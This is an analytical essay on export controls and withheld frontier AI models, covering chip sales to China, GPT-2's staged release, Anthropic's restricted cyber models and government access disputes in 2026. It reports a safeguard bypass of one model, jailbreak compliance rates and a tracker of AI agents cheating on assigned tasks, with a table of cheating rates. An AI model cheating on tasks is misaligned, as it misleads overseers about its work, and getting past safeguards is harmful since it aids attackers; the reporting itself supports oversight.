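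Beijing's policy was more complicated than a ban. Officials regarded American chips as a stopgap until domestic manufacturers caught up, and considered requiring H200 buyers to buy a certain share of Chinese chips as well, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first licensed deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August 2026, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

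By November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that an eight-chip server was selling on the mainland for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in its third quarter but has stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

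The prices suggest that CUDA still has a strong hold on Chinese developers, but their government has decided to override it. This weakens the theory that sales bring influence, because the United States can't gain much by threatening to cut off chips that Beijing is already keeping out.

Huang would answer that the damage was done earlier. In an interview recorded a few weeks before he resigned, which Business Today quoted in *Nvidia's China dilemma*, he called the controls a mistake that was "hard to unwind". He may be right. A government whose supply has been cut off, restored and cut off again would be foolish to rely on it, whatever it thought before 2022.

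### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

China almost certainly would have built some AI chips of its own even without the export controls. Beijing created its national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei had an AI chip and the software to program it years before the first controls. China's push for domestic suppliers also extends well beyond the products that Washington withheld. The Decoder cites a rule requiring companies that build chip factories in China to get at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, with an eventual goal of 100 percent.

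But in the early 2020s, Chinese companies bought almost nothing but Nvidia, despite years of official encouragement to buy Chinese. The controls gave Huawei customers it had failed to attract by itself. Its chip revenue will reach about $12 billion this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The same article cites an estimate by analysts at Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years. (Huang's 50 percent and Bernstein's 66 probably measure slightly different things.)

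Losing Chinese customers may matter more to Nvidia than losing their money. Nvidia improved CUDA partly by fixing problems that demanding AI developers found. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could now help Huawei improve its own platform, CANN, in the same way, because chip scarcity gives them a reason to get the most out of Huawei's chips and the controls push them to do more of their work on those chips. If so, the United States will have hastened the growth of a rival programming platform. This is the best-supported part of Huang's argument, and it concerns a technical standard.

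Huang's account omits that the controls also held Huawei back. The United States withheld both the finished chips and the means of making good substitutes. With Japanese and Dutch help, it restricted the machines that print the finest circuits, and it later restricted advanced memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's manufacturer to be stuck with circuits of roughly the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade, at about half the density that Nvidia can get from TSMC in Taiwan. American refusals to sell drones did not limit Chinese or Turkish drone factories in this way. In terms of the worked example, refusing orders helped the rival improve, but the restrictions on machines and memory have limited how far it can go.

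Selling the chips would also have had a downside. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that if China had received three million H200s in 2026, its own chipmakers could not have matched the computing power of those imports before 2028, and perhaps not before 2029. Someone who thinks China would misuse this computing power could reasonably accept a stronger Huawei in the 2030s to prevent that.

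### Computing power as leverage

Supporters of the controls can argue that withholding chips strengthens a country's influence over AI rules, because computing power is itself a source of that influence. On their view, the country with the most computing power trains the most capable models, discovers their dangers first, and can slow down for safety without being overtaken at once. It also has something to offer in negotiations with a country that is short of chips.

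In a study, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about a 16-to-1 advantage over China in computing power for training AI, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which reports these figures, the institute attributes the small gap partly to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The institute also expects American-designed chips, including smuggled and rented ones, to provide about 65 percent of China's AI computing power in 2027. On that forecast, China will still depend on the United States for computing power after five years of controls.

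So Washington has leverage, but it has mostly used it for purposes other than AI standards. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked renewed H20 sales to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. The H200 decision also followed trade talks, and it gave the Treasury a share of the revenue. Beijing is not known to have accepted any rule on AI safety in return for either chip. Reva Goujon, an analyst at Rhodium Group, read Beijing's restrictions on the H200 as an attempt to see what bigger concessions it could get.

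To use chips to bargain over AI rules, Washington would have to sell them if China agreed and stop if China broke its word. Beijing has no reason to agree to such rules if no president would ever lift the controls, and little more reason if a president lifts them in exchange for magnets. Chips already delivered would also keep working after an agreement failed. AI Frontiers suggests renting out computing power from American data centres instead, where the owner can check what customers are doing and cut them off. Washington could then threaten to cut off access more than once, but a Chinese company would be letting a foreign government see its most valuable work.

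Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips may not be a lasting chokepoint. Smuggling is widespread, better algorithms reduce the computing power a developer needs, and a country may gain more from using AI widely than from having the best model. The paper cites DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals despite the controls.

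The objection about algorithms is weaker than it sounds, because American developers can use better algorithms too and have more chips to run them on. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's hardware also suggests that better algorithms did not end its dependence on Nvidia. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit what Chinese companies can do. Its point about smuggling is harder to answer, because a buyer who can get the chips illegally has less reason to accept conditions for getting them legally.

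Chatham House wants several layers of control rather than chip controls alone: thresholds on the computing power used for training, limits on who can query powerful models and at what scale, and checks on who uses them through the cloud. The November 2026 rule is a step towards the cloud checks. But a data centre will accept such checks only while it can't get comparable chips from a supplier that doesn't require them, so the layers still depend on American chips being hard to replace.

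Chatham House's most telling criticism concerns the effect of US export policy on America's own partners. Officials stopped enforcing the diffusion rule after four months and changed the policy on the H20 twice in one year. Governments that have to plan data centres years ahead have responded partly by investing in "sovereign" AI that depends less on Washington. The United States never refused these governments chips outright, so if it loses influence over them, its unpredictability will have contributed more than its export ban on China.

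## Frontier AI models held back from release or from foreigners

A company that has delivered a chip or a reactor can't easily take it back, but a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can cut off a customer within hours and later restore access. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic switched them off worldwide and switched them back on less than three weeks later.

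Models are also harder to withhold for long. A trained model is a file, so anyone who steals or downloads it has the whole product, and a rival can learn a good deal from a model's answers alone. The American lead is also short. The best Chinese models are roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones, according to estimates in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*. By comparison, European enrichment plants took about a decade to become serious rivals to the American ones, and Huawei is still years behind Nvidia. In terms of the earlier worked example, the buyer's best alternative is already good and keeps improving, so the supplier can't ask for much and has only a few months to ask.

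### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent English, but published only a small version with 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the full version to produce propaganda and spam cheaply. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

Other groups caught up before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a similar one more than five times as large as the version OpenAI was holding back. Soon afterwards a team at Brown University published its own full-size version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate.

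The substitute, which anyone could download, therefore took about six months to arrive. But several groups that could have published a large model earlier had chosen not to. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington both adopted staged release, explicitly following OpenAI. For a while, rivals copied OpenAI's restraint, the opposite of what critics of withholding predict.

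Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group that OpenAI belonged to, thought it was a useful experiment that had led researchers to discuss when to publish. Larger models were already public by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete test case.

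The practice survived mainly among companies that sell access to their models. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020 only through its own servers and never published the parameters, which suited both its revenue and its safety concerns. Other companies had no obligation to follow the example set with GPT-2, and Meta and later many Chinese companies published their models' parameters.

### A model for defenders only

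On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

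Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool, which it expected them to have soon.

OpenAI had a similar cyber model within weeks, but didn't undercut Anthropic's restrictions. It ran a comparable programme, Daybreak, for its model, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Both companies chose who could use their most dangerous product, even though they compete hard for customers.

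Anthropic seems to have gained influence by holding Mythos back. It invited other companies to help set industry standards and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. The Council on Foreign Relations credits the appearance of Mythos with turning the White House from deregulation towards caution about AI risk. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models before release. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials for weeks while they developed the approach.

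This case shows that a developer can have a lot of influence over safety rules while refusing to sell the model that gives it that influence. It doesn't prove that withholding a model brings influence, because officials were alarmed by what the model could do and might have been more alarmed if anyone could have bought it.

The European Union had much less say. By May the European Commission, the EU's executive, had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to the model, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested it directly. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own cyber model unprompted. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators depended on companies to volunteer access.

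### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering the company to keep both from every foreign national, including its foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific reason.

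Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bradford's last condition for rules to spread abroad is that a product be hard to adapt for different places. That condition also held here, and as a result an American rule about foreigners cut off Americans too.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, foreigners could get elsewhere any dangerous help that this bypass would have given them. The order did keep them from Mythos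 5, whose abilities went much further.

Security executives and researchers led by Alex Stamos, formerly of Facebook, made the same complaint in an open letter, arguing that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Officials had another worry. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that unauthorised people had got into restricted models, which is a good reason to doubt that a company's list of trusted users would keep others out.

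On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. In its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department said Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

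This gave Washington more say over safety requirements. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to let officials test the models' safeguards as well as their abilities, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. A new filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. As with encryption in 1996, the government used export controls to change what an American seller did, which required no agreement from foreign buyers.

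Anthropic kept a hand in the drafting. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began writing a common scale for the severity of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The proposal scores each one on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
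- how easily someone else could find it

On this scale, the bypass that provoked the order would score low on the first point because free tools could do the same. The company that lost its product for 18 days was thus helping to write the test for when such an order is justified. It also asked Congress to replace these orders with a transparent process set out in law.

### Permission to launch

Before Anthropic's models were available again, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got a preview on 26 June.

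OpenAI's own safety standard allowed it to go ahead with the release, because the strongest version, Sol, had not reached the "critical" level of cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on two web browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one. OpenAI said it was staggering the release because the review system that the June executive order called for did not exist yet, and that this was not its preferred way to launch a model.

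The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The delay was too short for a rival to exploit, and the restriction applied to Americans and foreigners alike. But control over access changed. The Next Web reported in July that new early-access partners for the strongest models would need explicit government approval, while a White House official maintained that participation was voluntary. Even if it is voluntary, companies are likely to participate after seeing a competitor lose two models.

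### Who tests first

Britain set up AISI in 2023. Companies have no legal duty to give it anything, but the leading ones usually let it test models before release because it has built up enough skill and trust. It was among the outside testers of Fable 5's safeguards. Its influence comes from what it finds, because a company that learns of a weakness before launch can still fix it.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI. It was the first major model to bypass the institute, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could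 withhold new AI models*.

Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint, citing Politico, quotes an official who said this was policy "because they're American companies". The official explained that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. That aim is reasonable if a model can find holes in those systems, and a delay of a week or two might achieve it. But the official's claim that the policy had applied to every new model is hard to believe, because AISI had an early look at GPT-6 Astra.

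A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who was at the United Nations proposing a single set of global AI standards, with AISI in a leading role. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

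In October the White House reversed the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Britain had lost part of its say for a few weeks and regained it by asking an ally, but it now knew it could lose it the same way again. Narayan planned to argue that Britain needed to develop more technology itself.

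### What the allies concluded

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, drew a similar lesson from the June order. Speaking in Ireland just before the G7 summit in France, he said that nobody had done anything wrong but countries would be wrong not to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Associated Press, *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

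The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, said American limits could harden European attitudes by adding to fears that outsiders might switch a critical technology "on and off" (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*).

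These complaints are about reliability. None of the three said that Washington had lost the right to a view on safety, and Canada even welcomed a plan for American leadership. At a closed lunch during the summit, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that nothing binding came of the proposal.

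The order did give Washington considerable leverage over its allies. By July it was deciding which NATO members could use the most capable cyber models, and several were impatient for access (Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*). There is no public sign that it asked any of them to adopt a safety rule in return. It has also shown little interest in common rules. Finland and Norway, backed by 20 other countries and the EU, want to create an international organisation to monitor AI safety (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). If the United States has no part in designing it, that will be because its president calls the most extreme risks a "hoax", rather than because Canadians lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days.

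Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, The Next Web reported that month. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. American companies that had withheld models from most of the world in the spring had a say in this weak text, while their government, which wasn't there, had none.

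### Europe's market

The EU can regulate frontier models without building them, because its AI Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the provisions published on EUR-Lex, it can also appoint independent experts and request technical access, including to source code. The Decoder's remark in May about volunteers was therefore partly out of date by the autumn.

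Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, still think this power is hollow, because Europe governs the technology but does not control the capabilities that make it powerful. They cite the Commission's action plan of 7 July, in which the Commission concedes that companies develop frontier capabilities mostly outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who gets them.

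Europe's experience with Mythos gives them some support. Before the June order, Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to use the model. On 1 July the Commission said ENISA did not yet have access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA received Mythos 5 on 10 September, three months after its launch, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported. By then American organisations had Mythos 5.1.

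But Sevenard and Cook conflate two European goals. Europe wants to use the best models, for instance to repair its own software, and a law on market access can't compel a foreign company to sell them. Europe also wants whatever companies do sell there to be safer. The Act serves this second goal in the way Bradford describes, as long as companies want European customers more than they dislike the rules. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and it could hardly have expected answers without a market to offer.

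A company can still avoid much of this by not selling a model in Europe, for instance by limiting it to American organisations, or by not selling it at all. As developers withhold their strongest models more often, the Act will cover fewer of the models most worth inspecting. Critics in Europe also say the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few people.

Washington can also push back on European law directly. Earlier in 2026, before the order, it pressed the Commission to soften its rules for large online platforms. Regnier said the EU's rulebook was "not negotiable" while announcing a dialogue about it, and one member of the European Parliament called the dialogue a total capitulation (HotNews.ro's *„Îi pupă inelul iar și iar*, from a Politico report). That dispute was about social media and app stores, and the pressure came from trade.

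### Why developers won't pause alone

AI developers apply the argument against withholding to their own work. Anthropic has long said that powerful AI is probably coming whatever it does, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. It also says that much safety research needs the most capable models.

Anthropic has held back a model before. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became so popular that Anthropic probably lost its chance to lead the consumer market by waiting. Anthropic still kept its influence over safety rules. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to specific dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months,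 and in 2025 California made them compulsory for the largest developers. Anthropic was a small seller when it published its policy, but it had a model near the frontier and people who understood it.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if a model's dangers exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company withdrew that commitment, except when it led other developers and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

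Part of this argument is hard to dispute, since nobody expects xAI or Moonshot to stop because Anthropic has. The loss of influence is less certain and depends on how long the pause lasts. Officials worked with Anthropic on the June order because it knew what the newest models could do, and a company two years behind would have had little to tell them. A pause of a few months may not reduce influence in this way. The biologists who paused for seven months before and during Asilomar lost nothing, though they had no commercial rivals. Anthropic also gave up some credibility with lawmakers by withdrawing the promise, since a company known to be willing to stop can warn them more convincingly than one that has explained why it won't.

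On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought training should stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

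A developer that withholds a model but uses it internally can still use it to build the next one. It therefore needn't fall behind, which makes the usual warning about rivals much weaker. But everyone else, including AISI, the Commission and the defenders who benefited from Glasswing, can no longer see what the model can do. A company that wanted to influence public rules would have to find another way to show regulators the evidence.

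Amodei's answer is to make everyone slow down together. In September he called for outside evaluators and a waiver from competition law that would let companies coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observed that Europe had written much of this into law a year earlier, which Amodei did not mention. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call, forming a broader group than the one that had collapsed within hours during the Pentagon dispute.

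In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause. The legislation would create a supplier cartel enforced by the state, and no American developer could gain by defecting.

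It would not bind Chinese developers, so the wait has to fit inside the American lead. The share of the lead that one wait uses up is at most

length of the wait / length of the lead

The table uses the range of three to eight months given earlier, and the Institute for Progress's estimate of six and a half.

| American lead | Share used by a 60-day wait | Share used by a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
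| 3 months | 66% | 99% |
| 6.5 months | 30% | 45% |
| 8 months | 25% | 37% |

These are upper limits, because other research would continue during the wait. Chinese developers also learn from the outputs of American models, so later American releases would slow them a little too. But the United States could lose time again with each generation of models. With a lead of six and a half months, it could comfortably wait once and perhaps twice, but after that it would need a wider lead or an agreement with China. Chip controls are the main way to widen the lead, which is one reason Amodei supports them.

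David Sacks, who advises the president, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. The suspicion is fair, and lawmakers could address it by applying the rules only to the most capable models. But more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked in July for government help to pace automated AI development. Their request is harder to explain as self-interest, because many of them own shares that would be worth less if the industry slowed.

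### Are the rivals' rules weaker?

The most important rivals are Chinese companies that publish their models' parameters. The leading American developers mostly keep theirs private, and that long-standing refusal left a gap. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face found that over the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' new open models accounted for 17 percent of downloads and American ones for about 16 percent. Chinese models had therefore spread widely before Mythos existed, so the refusals of 2026 can't explain their rise. People choose them because they are cheap and anyone can adapt them and run them privately.

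The published models have weaker limits on use, almost by their nature. Anthropic can watch for attacks, block a technique two weeks after learning of it and close an account. Once Moonshot has published a model, it can do none of this for copies running on other people's machines. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a skilled user can remove that training at modest cost.

Knowledge that a developer leaves out of a model is harder to put back. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. No American law required Moonshot to give up that performance. But its previous model had scored 33 percent, so even after the filtering, anyone can download a model that is far better at hacking than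 the last one, and nobody can recall it.

Tests of model behavior have had mixed results. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. However, CAISI belongs to a government that wants people to buy American products, and the models are now old. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a tracker of how often AI agents cheat on assigned tasks in 25 scenarios.

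| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two models at the bottom are American, and one comes from the same company as a model near the top. The tracker doesn't contradict CAISI, because cheating on a task is a different fault from helping a criminal. But it does mean that a buyer can't assume an American model is careful.

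American policy also treats open models more leniently. White House officials told AI companies that the government planned to review only "closed" models for security risks, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. A practical reason for this is that Washington cannot control a file on a Chinese server. But the policy puts the most scrutiny on the models whose makers can still correct a mistake. The European Act at least covers the most capable open models, though it would be hard to enforce against one that thousands of people have already copied.

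The June order may have helped these rivals by making American models less dependable. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that allies won't adopt a model if Washington can cut it off without warning, and that they will be equally wary if the developer can quietly weaken it. Anthropic had apologised on 11 June for silently limiting Fable 5's answers to users suspected of trying to copy the model. A foreign government that downloads a Chinese model doesn't face either risk.

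The earlier arithmetic can show the size of this effect. Suppose a buyer values an American model at 100 and a downloadable Chinese one at 80, so that the American supplier can impose conditions costing up to 20. If the buyer now sees a one-in-ten chance of a sudden cut-off that would cost it 50, the American model is worth 5 less to it:

100 − 0.1 × 50 = 95

The limit on conditions falls from 20 to 15, so the supplier has lost a quarter of its leverage over a buyer it still serves. It would lose more if it cut off access again. A published rule about when the government may intervene would lower the buyer's estimate of the risk, which is a commercial reason for the legal process that Anthropic asked for in June. Allied governments have so far shown little public sign of abandoning American models, but most have had only a few months to look for alternatives.
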